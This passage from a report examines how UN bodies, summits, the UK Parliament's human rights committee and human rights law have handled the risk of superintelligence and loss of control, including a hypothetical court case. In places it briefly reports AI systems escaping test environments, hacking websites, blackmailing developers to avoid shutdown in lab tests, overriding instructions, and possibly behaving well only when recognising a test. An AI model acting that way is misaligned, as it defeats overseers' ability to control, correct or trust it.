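- clearer liability for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

Governments also planned confidential channels for whistleblowers. The Call is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, and the promise to build in a way to interrupt systems directly addresses the shutdown problem. But a company can comply by installing an off switch that works on today's models and might fail on a superintelligence.

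The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that countries could still supervise models in different ways. Two weeks later, according to dpa-AFX, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories, and argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before selling in a market. If governments required this, the Call would become binding in practice, but for now it remains a voluntary pledge.

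### Bridgetown

Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Goldberg asked Gill why they had called it. Gill cited recent incidents in which AI models hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. He also wanted the discussion to include countries that don't build the most advanced systems.

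In his speech, Guterres cited leading developers' warnings about existential risks (WAM, 2026). Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that he asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight. At the closing press conference, he described the hosts' call more modestly, as an appeal to begin discussions.

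Participants did not agree on the framework or on a date. The organisers had never planned to negotiate a text, and Gill said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. The two hosts, rather than the governments present, issued the final declaration. In it, the hosts proposed a fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity, with a first target of about $3 billion, but named no donors. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from the US or Chinese government, and noted that both had stayed out of earlier safety initiatives.

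Gill suggested that the framework might include comparable tests, lessons from serious incidents and near misses, stronger national defences, and perhaps insurance for the remaining risk. There is much to do on national defences, since rich countries have about 500 computer incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Most of these measures suit dangers that a country can recover from, though, and neither insurance nor lessons learned afterwards would help against extinction. Independent oversight of the most capable models would do more to reduce the risk from superintelligence, but it is the part that would most need American and Chinese consent.

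Mottley treated safety as a condition that a small country could impose on its AI suppliers. She wanted AI companies to pay if one of their agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and the right to switch off any system her government bought. This was a better answer to the old suspicion about access, which had led some developing countries in the Compact talks to treat safety as a condition that rich countries would impose on them. Barbados has little bargaining power alone, but a few dozen countries might get these terms if they all demanded them in their contracts.

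Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so the follow-up depends on other people. He said he would advise his successor to give special attention to controlling AI, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. The second Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and Switzerland's AI summit is due that June.

### Whether the UN was ahead

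Dwan told Goldberg that the UN had "arguably been ahead of many different organizations" on AI, or at least level with them. She has a good case on AI in general. Diplomats were discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, when few parliaments had debated them, and UNESCO's members agreed on their AI principles a year before ChatGPT appeared.

None of her early examples is about superintelligence. In 2016, a White House committee described how AI might make humans extinct, seven years before Guterres raised the matter. He did so a few months before von der Leyen and more than a year before China's safety framework. But Guterres was speaking for himself, and the UN's member states left the subject out of both the civilian resolutions and the Compact in 2024.

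The UN fell further behind on research. British officials published their paper on the future risks of advanced AI in October 2023, almost three years before the UN panel's brief. The UN also has no equivalent of Britain's laboratory, which tests models for signs that they might escape control.

Dwan helped with the Compact, so she is partly judging her own work. But she volunteers that safety was unpopular in those talks and that broad support for discussing it is very recent. Her account of the Compact is more useful than her general claim because it explains how an organisation could debate AI for a decade and still avoid the question of whether people would stay in charge of it.

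## What human rights bodies have said

The UN human rights office and the large human rights organisations have worked on AI for years, mainly on discrimination, surveillance, privacy and people's right to challenge decisions about them. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, and a human rights committee of the British Parliament recommended a ban on developing superintelligence. The two statements came within a week of each other.

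### The High Commissioner's office, 2021 to early 2026

In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously endanger human rights, to last until adequate safeguards existed. She also wanted governments to ban systems that could not be used in line with human rights law. Her office (OHCHR) had just published a report on privacy, covering profiling, face recognition in public places and automated decisions about people. She warned of "catastrophic" effects, meaning effects on people whose rights governments and companies ignored.

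Michelle Bachelet, then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked for a halt to some AI systems eighteen months before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its pause letter. Her halt would have stopped police forces from buying face recognition software without limiting which models companies could train. FLI's pause would have applied only to training.

Türk took over in October 2022. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, he said that recent advances in AI put human agency, human dignity and all human rights at serious risk. He did not connect this very broad warning to extinction. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit, his office published a list of the risks of generative AI, sorted by the human rights they threaten, such as privacy, equality and work. Extinction does not fit obviously into such a list because it would end all of those rights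 at once.

Türk still put present harms first in February 2026, while attending the AI summit in New Delhi. When Sharma (2026) asked him in *UN rights chief* about the biggest human rights risks from AI's rapid expansion, he named inequity, then bias and discrimination. He wanted companies to assess a system's effect on human rights when they design, launch and market it, much as drug companies have to test a product before they sell it.

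In the same interview he compared AI to Frankenstein's monster, "something that you don't control anymore". His example was the hate speech against the Rohingya that spread on social media in Myanmar. The company failed to control its platform's effect on society, but it could have changed the platform or switched it off at any time, so this is not the loss of control that people fear from superintelligence. He came closer to that fear at the end, when he said that the world could end up with wars that people no longer control, though that is a worry about weapons.

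### Türk's speech of 7 September 2026

Seven months later Türk opened a session of the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected member states. He spoke for about half an hour, mostly about wars, repression and poverty, and gave roughly a tenth of the speech to AI. In *HRC 63*, Türk (2026) said he shared the concerns of people in the industry that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". This appears to be the first time a serving High Commissioner has named the risk so plainly.

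He called for countries that host AI companies, and those in the supply chain, to agree on red lines, and for independent experts to verify companies' claims. He also called for companies to work together much more closely on security, and for "cast iron guarantees" of safety to be in place before it is too late. Including the supply chain was sensible because it brings in countries that have no leading AI company but make something the companies need, such as the Netherlands, which supplies the machines that make advanced chips.

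Türk also said that an AI system is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. Both had already happened, the first in the July attack on Hugging Face and the second in laboratory tests, so his standard would rule out some systems that are far from superintelligent. Evaluators could at least check for this behaviour, whereas they have no comparable way to check for "superintelligence". But a mediocre model can escape a badly built test environment, and a much more capable one might behave well because it recognises the test.

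The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out how far such red lines are from existing law. The EU already bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, but none of its bans limits what a system may be capable of. The article also notes that the Human Rights Council cannot bind governments.

Türk relied on what industry insiders had said, as Guterres had done in 2023, and offered no analysis of his own. The speech counts as naming on the four-level scale. Shortly after naming the risk, he returned to AI's effects on jobs, democracy and the environment. He had earlier complained that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI. That complaint links his old concerns to the new one, because someone who thinks a few companies already have too much power needs little persuading that they should not build a superintelligence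 unsupervised.

He promised to write to AI companies within days and urge them to reduce the risks under their control. The Next Web reported that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the speech, but the UN's transcript contains no company names. It is unclear what came of the letters. A High Commissioner can't compel a company to answer, so the letters' value depends largely on whether he publishes them and any replies.

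### The Joint Committee's inquiry

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses of the British Parliament, examines human rights issues and checks whether government bills respect human rights. It began an inquiry into AI in July 2025. Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights* reports that the inquiry would focus on privacy, discrimination and remedies for people harmed by AI. Superintelligence was not among its stated subjects.

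The Joint Committee on Human Rights received more than 70 written submissions and held ten public sessions. On 29 October it heard from Amnesty International UK, Privacy International, Big Brother Watch and Glitch, a charity that campaigns against online abuse (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). Lord Alton, the independent peer who chaired the session, wrote that he had quoted Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on the existential threats from AI to explain why the inquiry mattered (Alton, 2025).

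The web page for the UK Parliament's inquiry *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* lists the witnesses for early 2026. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, three British regulators, AI minister Kanishka Narayan and LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop safe AI. At the last session, on 25 February, members asked about existential risk alongside misinformation and child safety, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Existential risk came up in this inquiry into human rights and AI regulation partly because members kept raising it.

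### Yampolskiy and Mollick

On 17 December 2025 the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned two American professors by video. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville has written about the dangers of superintelligence for more than a decade, and Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School studies how AI affects work and education. The committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025) from that session is the fullest record of a human rights body discussing superintelligence.

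Yampolskiy first told members they had to separate the "mundane issues" of privacy, algorithmic bias and unemployment from existential risk. Privacy and bias were two of the three subjects the committee had set out to study. He then argued that it did not matter whether anyone trusted the AI companies, because the companies did not know how to control what they were building. He said none of them had published a peer-reviewed paper, a patent or even a rigorous blog post explaining how to control a superintelligence.

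He expected that between 2027 and 2030 AI would match people at any work done on a computer, and he put the chance of this at about 90%. He expected superintelligence to follow soon after, once AI was designing better AI. In his view, the gap between such a system and the cleverest people would be like the gap between people and squirrels, so nobody could predict what it would do.

Lord Murray, a Conservative peer, asked how anyone could stop it. Yampolskiy said that no single measure would work, and suggested several:

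- persuading the heads of AI companies that their own survival is at stake
- encouraging AI built for one scientific problem, such as protein folding
- treating superintelligence as a matter of national and international security
- banning its development wherever a government has the power to do so.

Yampolskiy also proposed that inspectors could identify dangerous research by checking how varied the training data is. A general system needs data about almost everything, whereas a biology tool may need only DNA sequences. But this rule would also cover every ordinary chatbot, since companies train those on similarly broad data. He admitted that such measures would at best delay the problem.

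The Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne had brought a book that someone had posted to him, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He reminded the witnesses that the right to life is the most fundamental human right, and asked how worried they were about superintelligence on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy answered "Eleven" and, when Swayne asked whether people should build bunkers, said they would not help.

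Mollick was more sceptical and rated his concern at four or five, but he told members, "do not let the five discourage you from listening to the 11s on this". He expected AI to remain very good at some tasks and poor at others, and thought that work, schools and mental health needed attention whatever happened later. In his view, these immediate problems and existential risk call for different policies. Regulators cannot know in advance what harm today's AI will do, so he wanted them to watch closely and respond fast, but that approach would not help with a disaster from which nobody recovers.

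He also gave an example that should make everyone cautious about forecasts. In 2022, leading forecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI insiders 8%, that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that standard in 2025. This is evidence against dismissing fast progress, but it also weakens Yampolskiy's 90% estimate, because he took his dates from prediction markets.

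The last question was what the committee should recommend. Mollick asked for a fast-moving advisory body that stays close to the most advanced models, and for public investment in a few useful areas such as tutoring. Yampolskiy asked the committee to declare uncontrolled general superintelligence a threat to national security, ban its development in Britain and seek a worldwide ban. He added that research could resume if people ever worked out how to control such a system indefinitely.

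### What the committee recommended

The committee agreed its report on 9 September 2026, two days after Türk's speech and one day after its chair, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Committees usually draft their reports over weeks, so Türk probably had no influence on this one.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September 2026, is mostly about present harms. Its summary concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. Its examples are sexual deepfakes of women and girls, prisoner profiling that affects ethnic minorities most, software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, and face recognition in public places. The committee found that people often do not know AI was used in a decision about them, which makes it very hard to complain.

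The committee's report contains 233 paragraphs, 39 conclusions and 20 recommendations, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. One recommendation proposes an outright ban on AI that manipulates people below the level of awareness, guesses their emotions or misuses their biometric data. The ban would also cover the "development and provision of very powerful AI systems", such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence, which the committee says risk widespread and very serious harm, including through a capacity to evade effective human control. Ministers would hold a public consultation before settling the exact list.

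The committee's proposed ban goes further than most earlier proposals because it includes AGI, while FLI's statement and Sobel's bill are aimed at superintelligence. Read literally, it would outlaw what OpenAI and London-based Google DeepMind say they are trying to build. Because the ban covers "development", it would apply even to a model that a company never meant to sell.

But the sentence could mean a ban on all AGI and superintelligence, because such systems are dangerous, or a ban on only those that carry the risk of very serious harm. On the second reading, a company could go ahead once it had shown its system was controllable, which is close to what Yampolskiy proposed. The committee did not draft any clauses, so a government that accepted the recommendation would have to choose between the two readings.

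The committee also reasoned differently from the campaigners. It based its ban on "very serious human rights risks", so in its report superintelligence is an extreme case of a harm that members already knew how to discuss. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, the group behind Sobel's bill, argues at length in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that superintelligence would overpower governments and undermine every nation's sovereignty. Yampolskiy also talked about national security.

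The ban was easy to miss because neither the summary nor the committee's press release mentions AGI or superintelligence. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Sobel said that the bill was fundamentally about people knowing when AI takes part in decisions that affect them. He had just introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, so he almost certainly thought the subject was important. Members may have feared that a sentence about superintelligence would dominate the headlines, or they may have agreed more firmly on the rest.

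Several other recommendations would reduce the risk of losing control of AI, even if ministers rejected the ban. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, lists them. Developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to the AI Security Institute for testing. A new regulator would approve high-risk systems in advance, and could stop a launch or order a system off the market. These powers would work equally well against a biased hiring program and a model that evades its operators.

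The committee reached the same conclusion from its discussion of present harms. It found that British law puts responsibility mainly on whoever uses an AI system, and that developers can often pass on liability by contract. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the Human Rights Act applies only to public authorities, the Equality Act may not cover developers who sell to other businesses, and strict liability for defective products covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. Members wanted developers to bear more of the responsibility because they are best placed to prevent harm. People who worry about extinction want this too, but because the safety of a superintelligence can't be left to its customers.

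According to the same article, the report discusses models whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, and systems that ignore or override instructions, with the July attack as the example. The committee took evidence on loss of control, set out the problem and proposed a legal answer, which puts it somewhere between naming the risk and studying it. It cannot enact its proposal itself, because only Parliament as a whole can make law.

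### How ministers responded

Commenting on the report, Sobel said the government was not acting with any urgency. He argued that in a field moving this fast, waiting to see what happens means noticing the growing risks too late (TRT Haber, *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*).

In the government's first response, a spokesperson said that AI was advancing at an extraordinary pace, with both opportunities and risks, and that Britain had the best-resourced AI security institute in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. This did not address the committee's complaint that the institute cannot require a company to do anything.

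A government has two months to answer a committee. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, gave the deadline as 14 November. Ministers replied on 20 November. They stressed the role of existing regulators and did not promise a bill.

The government's position is partly defensible. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Ludlam and her colleagues, who are solicitors, doubt that one regulator could understand AI in both hospitals and law firms, and point out that developers keep changing their software after release. Both objections concern present uses of AI. No existing British regulator has superintelligence in its remit, so a reply that relies on existing regulators does not address that part of the recommendation.

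Burnham announced his G20 plan ten days after the reply, accepting the concern behind the committee's proposed ban but leaving legislation for later.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The committee also asked ministers for a timetable to ratify the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, negotiated it with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States and Japan. Britain, the United States and the EU signed it the day it opened for signature in September 2024.

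Governments that join the treaty must ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. That includes transparency, oversight, equal treatment, and a way for people to challenge decisions. Governments must also assess risks and consider whether to ban uses that are incompatible with human rights. The treaty does not mention extinction or superintelligence.

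The treaty's exemptions matter more for superintelligence than for any other kind of AI. The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Each government also decides whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or to deal with those companies through other measures. The treaty also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

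If a company trained a very capable model and used it only inside its own laboratory, the treaty would probably not cover the training. It might cover a test in which the model could reach the internet, because an escape could expose other people's private data. The July attack began during a test of this kind, so a court might well have found that the exemption did not apply, but only after the attack. For loss of control, the dangerous period may be before release, which the treaty covers least.

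The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It was still not in force in autumn 2026, according to the law-firm article on Mondaq. Britain had not ratified it by then.

### The rights organisations

Rights organisations tend to start with people whom a system has already harmed. Amnesty International investigated the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal and reported in 2021 that the tax authority's program had treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud. In 2023, Human Rights Watch examined a welfare program in Jordan that used an algorithm to rank poor families for cash payments, and found that it left out people in need. In both cases researchers could interview the victims and ask an agency to put things right, which would be impossible after human extinction.

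In 2023 Amnesty criticised the one-sentence statement on extinction. That October it joined more than a hundred organisations and individuals in an open letter about the Bletchley Park summit. They complained that the government had shut out workers and communities already affected by AI and focused on remote existential risks from systems built by companies that wanted to shape the rules.

The complaint about who attended was fair, because AI companies had far more influence over the agenda than benefit claimants did. The complaint about priorities depends on officials having a fixed amount of attention. That may be true of a two-day summit, but it was not true of the Joint Committee, which heard evidence from both Amnesty and Yampolskiy in the same inquiry and still wrote a report overwhelmingly about present harms.

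Some witnesses feared the opposite, that Parliament would regulate only future AI. Evidence published by the UK Parliament includes a complaint that the government described its promised AI bill as being about "tomorrow's models, not today's". A law that narrow would not protect a worker whose employer's software had marked her as a problem. The committee proposed a single bill to cover both current and future AI.

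Privacy International (2025) told the committee that in more than thirty years it had never seen a technology "deployed in the UK with this level of abandon". Its main recommendation was to treat AI like any other technology and expect it to comply with human rights. It also wanted Parliament to treat AI as infrastructure that creates new dependencies, and to protect the different groups it affects.

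Privacy International and Yampolskiy disagree about whether AI is "like any other technology." If AI is a tool, the law should hold its makers and users responsible, and talk of a machine seizing control only distracts from them. If AI might one day act against everyone's wishes, rules written for tools will fail when they matter most. The first view fits a welfare algorithm very well, and the second is hard to dismiss after the July attack. A legislature can take the first view of some systems and the second of others, as the Joint Committee did.

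Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* highlights the committee's call for an AI bill and does not mention superintelligence. After the government's deadline passed, Privacy International and other groups wrote to the prime minister and the AI minister to protest at the lack of commitments.

The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, works from the UN's principles on business and human rights. Under those principles, a company should look for the harm its products might do and prevent it, which Türk also called for in New Delhi. The duty isn't limited to small harms, so it could in theory apply to a company that admits its product might kill everyone.

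### Where the two groups meet

Human rights bodies and existential risk organizations came together over autonomous weapons long before they did over superintelligence. Human Rights Watch published a report on "killer robots" in 2012 and helped start an international campaign against them. FLI joined the cause with its 2015 letter, and in September 2026 OHCHR was one of FLI's partners for the forum on autonomous weapons in New York. That month Türk told the Human Rights Council of reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August, and that Ukraine had tested such weapons too. He wanted an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement.

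Rights lawyers and people who fear superintelligence oppose autonomous weapons for different reasons. The lawyers object that a machine cannot weigh the value of a life or answer for taking one. People who fear superintelligence do not want machines to have weapons and the freedom to use them. Neither group has to accept the other's reasons, so a joint forum on weapons is not evidence that OHCHR supports FLI's proposals on superintelligence.

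Mary Robinson belongs to both groups. She was president of Ireland, then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights from 1997 to 2002, and later the first chair of the Institute for Human Rights and Business. She chaired The Elders when they and FLI published their letter on existential threats in February 2024. In 2025 she signed both the call for AI red lines and the Statement on Superintelligence. Her signature did not bind her former office, and more than ten months passed before Türk told the Human Rights Council that he shared the concern.

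## Whether human rights law reaches a risk that has not yet harmed anyone

Human rights law requires governments to protect people from foreseeable threats to their lives, and a government can breach this duty before anyone dies. The duty probably covers a serious risk of extinction from AI. But someone who sued a government over that risk would probably lose, mainly because courts want a claimant who is in more danger than everyone else. This helps explain why there are no judgments on the subject, but much less about why human rights bodies said so little before September 2026, because most of their work doesn't need a claimant.

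### The duty to protect life

More than 170 countries have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that protects the right to life. A committee of 18 independent experts, the UN Human Rights Committee, monitors the treaty and publishes "general comments" on what it means. These comments carry weight with courts but do not bind governments.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, is about the right to life. Governments must take reasonable measures to protect people from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private companies, unless the measures would impose a disproportionate burden on the state. They must also act when the activities of companies on their territory directly and foreseeably endanger people abroad. Governments should also plan for disasters such as radioactive accidents and massive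 cyberattacks. The committee did not mention superintelligence, but all of these rules could apply to a company building it.

The UN Human Rights Committee has dealt with threats to humanity as a whole before. Its *CCPR General Comment No. 14* (1984) counted the design, testing and possession of nuclear weapons among the greatest threats to the right to life. In 2018 the committee added that even threatening to use weapons of mass destruction is incompatible with that right. The danger of nuclear weapons was easier to prove because they had already killed people in 1945. The nuclear powers kept their weapons anyway, but *Human Rights Versus Nuclear Weapons* (2021), from LCNP, a group of lawyers who oppose these weapons, describes renewed interest in using human rights law against them.

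On the environment, the committee told governments to "pay due regard to the precautionary approach", which roughly means acting against serious or irreversible harm without waiting for scientific certainty. It was stricter about autonomous weapons, saying that nobody should develop them and put them into operation until their use has been shown to respect the right to life. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. Campaigners want the same for superintelligence, but the committee's statement applies only to weapons.

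The UN Human Rights Committee did not intend the list in its comment on the right to life to be complete. At a drafting session, the chair reminded members that the comment was about that right, and that its drafters could not address every possible link to other subjects. The fact that the comment does not mention superintelligence is therefore weak evidence that members thought it fell outside the right.

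### The European Court's tests

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against members of the Council of Europe, and its judgments are binding. Its best-known test for the duty to protect life comes from *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). The police had received several warnings about a teacher obsessed with a pupil before he wounded the boy and killed the boy's father. The Court held that the police must act if they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person. The family lost because the Court did not think the police should have recognised such a risk in time.

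*Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) concerned a rubbish tip in Istanbul where methane exploded in 1993, burying nearby homes and killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier. The claimant did not have to show that anyone could have predicted which families would die. When an activity is dangerous to the public, the government must regulate it in advance. This duty fits an AI laboratory better than the one in *Osman*, but people had already died when *Öneryıldız* reached Strasbourg. In 1997, people living near a Swiss nuclear power station that had not had an accident lost a case about access to a court because they could not show they were in imminent danger.

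In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered harm that was partly still to come. An association of more than 2,000 Swiss women, with an average age of 73, and four of its members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. One of the four, who had a pacemaker, had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a hot day.

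All four women lost because the Court requires individuals to show that climate change exposes them to an especially severe risk and that they have a pressing need for individual protection. The association won because the Court let it act for its members without showing that any of them met this test. The judges found a breach of the right to respect for private and family life, which they read as including protection from serious climate harm. They also discussed the right to life, under which a claim requires a "real and imminent" risk. For climate change, they interpreted this as a serious and sufficiently ascertainable threat that is reasonably close in time, and took into account that the damage might be irreversible.

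### The climate opinion of 2025

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, went further in July 2025, when it answered questions from the General Assembly about climate change. Its judges unanimously advised that every country must take due care to prevent significant harm to the environment, even if it has not joined the climate treaties. A government can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies. The judges also thought governments should take future generations into account and should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay.

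The opinion is not binding, and it is about the environment. But nobody had to prove that they were a victim, because the General Assembly may ask the Court a legal question in the abstract. The Assembly, where no country has a veto, could ask a similar question about AI.

### A claim against Marland

Suppose an imaginary European country, Marland, has joined both treaties. Two companies there are trying to build a superintelligence. Several hundred AI researchers tell the prime minister in a letter that it has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone within ten years. Marland tests AI models that companies volunteer, but has no law on the subject. Anna, a 34-year-old nurse, sues the government, and so does a campaign group with 5,000 members. They lose in Marland's courts and apply to the European Court of Human Rights.

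The figure is realistic. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They work at MIRI and want a halt to AI development, so they emphasise the 38% rather than the 62% who did not put the chance that high.

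Anna would probably win on foreseeability, because the government had a written warning from many qualified people. But in the climate case, Switzerland did not dispute the science, so the Court could treat the danger as a fact. Marland would call experts who think extinction implausible, and the judges would have to decide whether a threat is foreseeable when experts disagree about it.

Anna faces a discouraging precedent. In 2008 the European Court refused to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, whose opponents feared it would destroy the planet. Germany's constitutional court rejected a similar complaint in 2010 and held that, however large the feared disaster, the complainant had to explain how the experiments could cause it. Anna has much better evidence, since some of the leading scientists in the field share her fear and AI agents have already escaped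 from tests. Her case would be stronger still if Marland's AI institute had issued a warning like the one Britain's institute sent to the prime minister in November 2026.

**Immediacy.** Anna would fail the *Osman* test, because the researchers did not identify anyone in particular danger and ten years is not immediate. Under the looser climate test, the result might depend on the date. In *Daniel Billy v Australia* (2022), the UN Human Rights Committee considered a claim that rising seas would make several islands uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. It found breaches of other rights but not of the right to life, because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. Marland would argue that it also still has time to protect people. Anna could reply that the last chance to stop a superintelligence may come before it has hurt anyone. She would probably win this point if the researchers had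 said two years instead of ten.

Anna would almost certainly fail the Court's test for victim status. Extinction would kill everyone in Marland, so she cannot show that she is unusually exposed. The Court does not accept claims on behalf of the public, and in the climate case it worried that a looser test "could cover virtually anybody". As a result, the more people a danger threatens, the harder it is for any one of them to sue. The Court normally examines a violation only after it has happened, but Anna cannot wait for that, because extinction would leave nobody to bring the case or decide it.

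The campaign group has a better chance. The Court let the Swiss association sue partly because climate change is a common concern of humankind, may be irreversible and will affect people who have no say in today's decisions. These reasons apply to extinction too. But the judges limited the exception to climate change, where they could also draw on a treaty that encourages environmental groups to go to court, and they might well refuse to extend it to AI. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* notes that the judgment's exact impact was still unclear more than a year later.

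If the Court admitted the group's claim, causation would be less of an obstacle. The group would have to prove only that regulation had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm", not that it would have prevented the disaster. Both companies are in Marland, which could inspect them at any time.

Marland would argue that if it stopped the two AI companies, a foreign rival would build the same system. Switzerland made a similar argument about its small share of global emissions, and the Court rejected it. But every tonne of carbon that Switzerland avoids emitting reduces warming slightly, while stopping the two companies might only delay a superintelligence by a year. The Court also relied on the climate treaties, under which each country has its own share of responsibility, and there is no such treaty on AI. The group's best reply is that a year's delay would give researchers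 more time to make the system safe.

**Reasonable measures.** The group could probably get a ruling that Marland must have some law on superintelligence, but not a ruling that Marland must ban it. In *Budayeva v Russia* (2008), a case about deadly mudslides, the Court said governments should regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. But governments have a wide choice in how they do this. Switzerland lost partly because it had not set a figure for its national emissions limit. Nobody has an equivalent figure for the risk from AI, so judges would find it hard to decide whether a law was strict enough. On this reasoning, Britain, which had no binding rules for developers of advanced models in December 2026, would be easier to sue than an EU country that applies the AI Act.

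Most of the leading companies are outside the Court's reach because they are based in the United States or China, which are not members of the Council of Europe. The United States has joined the Covenant but does not let individuals complain to the UN committee, and China has signed the Covenant without ratifying it.

### Whether rights law is the right tool

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that governments already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. In their view, precaution is a general principle of international law, which human rights bodies have built into the right to life, so governments cannot use uncertainty about AI as an excuse to do nothing. They turn to human rights law partly because it has courts and committees that can hear complaints, while it would be hard to find a tribunal to rule on precaution alone.

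The first step in Druzin and colleagues' argument is the most doubtful. They acknowledge that a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle, and that the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks precaution applies only to the environment. The UN committee also mentioned precaution only in its passage on the environment. Druzin and colleagues describe the risk from AI as "non-zero", but so was the risk from the collider. If any non-zero risk of extinction created a duty to regulate, courts would have no way to reject far-fetched claims. A duty that began only when a government's own experts gave a serious warning would be easier to defend.

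They also consider a weaker version, in which precaution permits governments to regulate but does not require it. This version may be more useful in the near future. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's appeal judges held that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country that restricted advanced AI could use the same defence if another country challenged the restrictions under trade law.

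The law professor John McGinnis argues that governments should not regulate AI for existential risk until they know more, because AI's benefits are certain while experts disagree about the danger. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Waiting, as McGinnis advises, is suitable only when a government can correct a mistake later.

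Hin-Yan Liu objects to human rights law itself, which he thinks has a monopoly on how people assess harm from AI. He wants to use a wider range of legal barriers. His point has some force because human rights treaties bind governments, not companies, and the UN's principles for companies are not legally enforceable. Human rights law can therefore require a government to regulate a laboratory, but it cannot directly require the laboratory to stop.

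Switzerland and most of the governments that joined the climate case on its side also objected on democratic grounds, arguing that the European Court should not become an enforcer of climate policy. The judges replied that they could rule when a policy affected people's rights, but accepted that they should leave elected governments wide discretion. With AI they would have more reason to hesitate, because they would also have to choose between groups of scientists who disagree.

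### People who do not exist yet

The right to life covers the deaths of the roughly eight billion people now alive, but it does not obviously cover the loss of everyone who might have lived later, which is Bostrom's main reason for ranking extinction above other disasters. In the Maastricht Principles of 2023, a group of legal experts argued that future generations have human rights. The European Court was more cautious in the climate case. It wrote that governments should also protect people whose rights may be severely affected in the future, but it used this as a reason to let associations sue and did not give the unborn a right to bring claims.

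The usual objection to rights for future people is that someone who does not exist cannot have rights. Supporters can answer that people will be alive in 2100 and will suffer from today's emissions, so somebody should be able to speak for them now. This answer does not work for extinction, which would leave no later people whose rights could have been violated. It works better for an existential catastrophe with survivors, such as a permanent dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power.

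Whether future generations have rights may matter less in court than in philosophy when the risk is extinction. A law that keeps a superintelligence from killing everyone now alive also protects their descendants, and a judge could order it without deciding whether those descendants have rights. Future generations would matter if a court had to weigh the law's cost against the possible loss, because counting them makes that loss much larger.

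### How much of the delay the law explains

The courts have been silent mostly because of the law. Judges cannot choose their subjects, and a lawyer with a client like Anna would probably advise her not to spend money on a case. The law also indirectly affected other human rights bodies, because lawyers and campaigners need victims to win cases and so built up their expertise on present harms.

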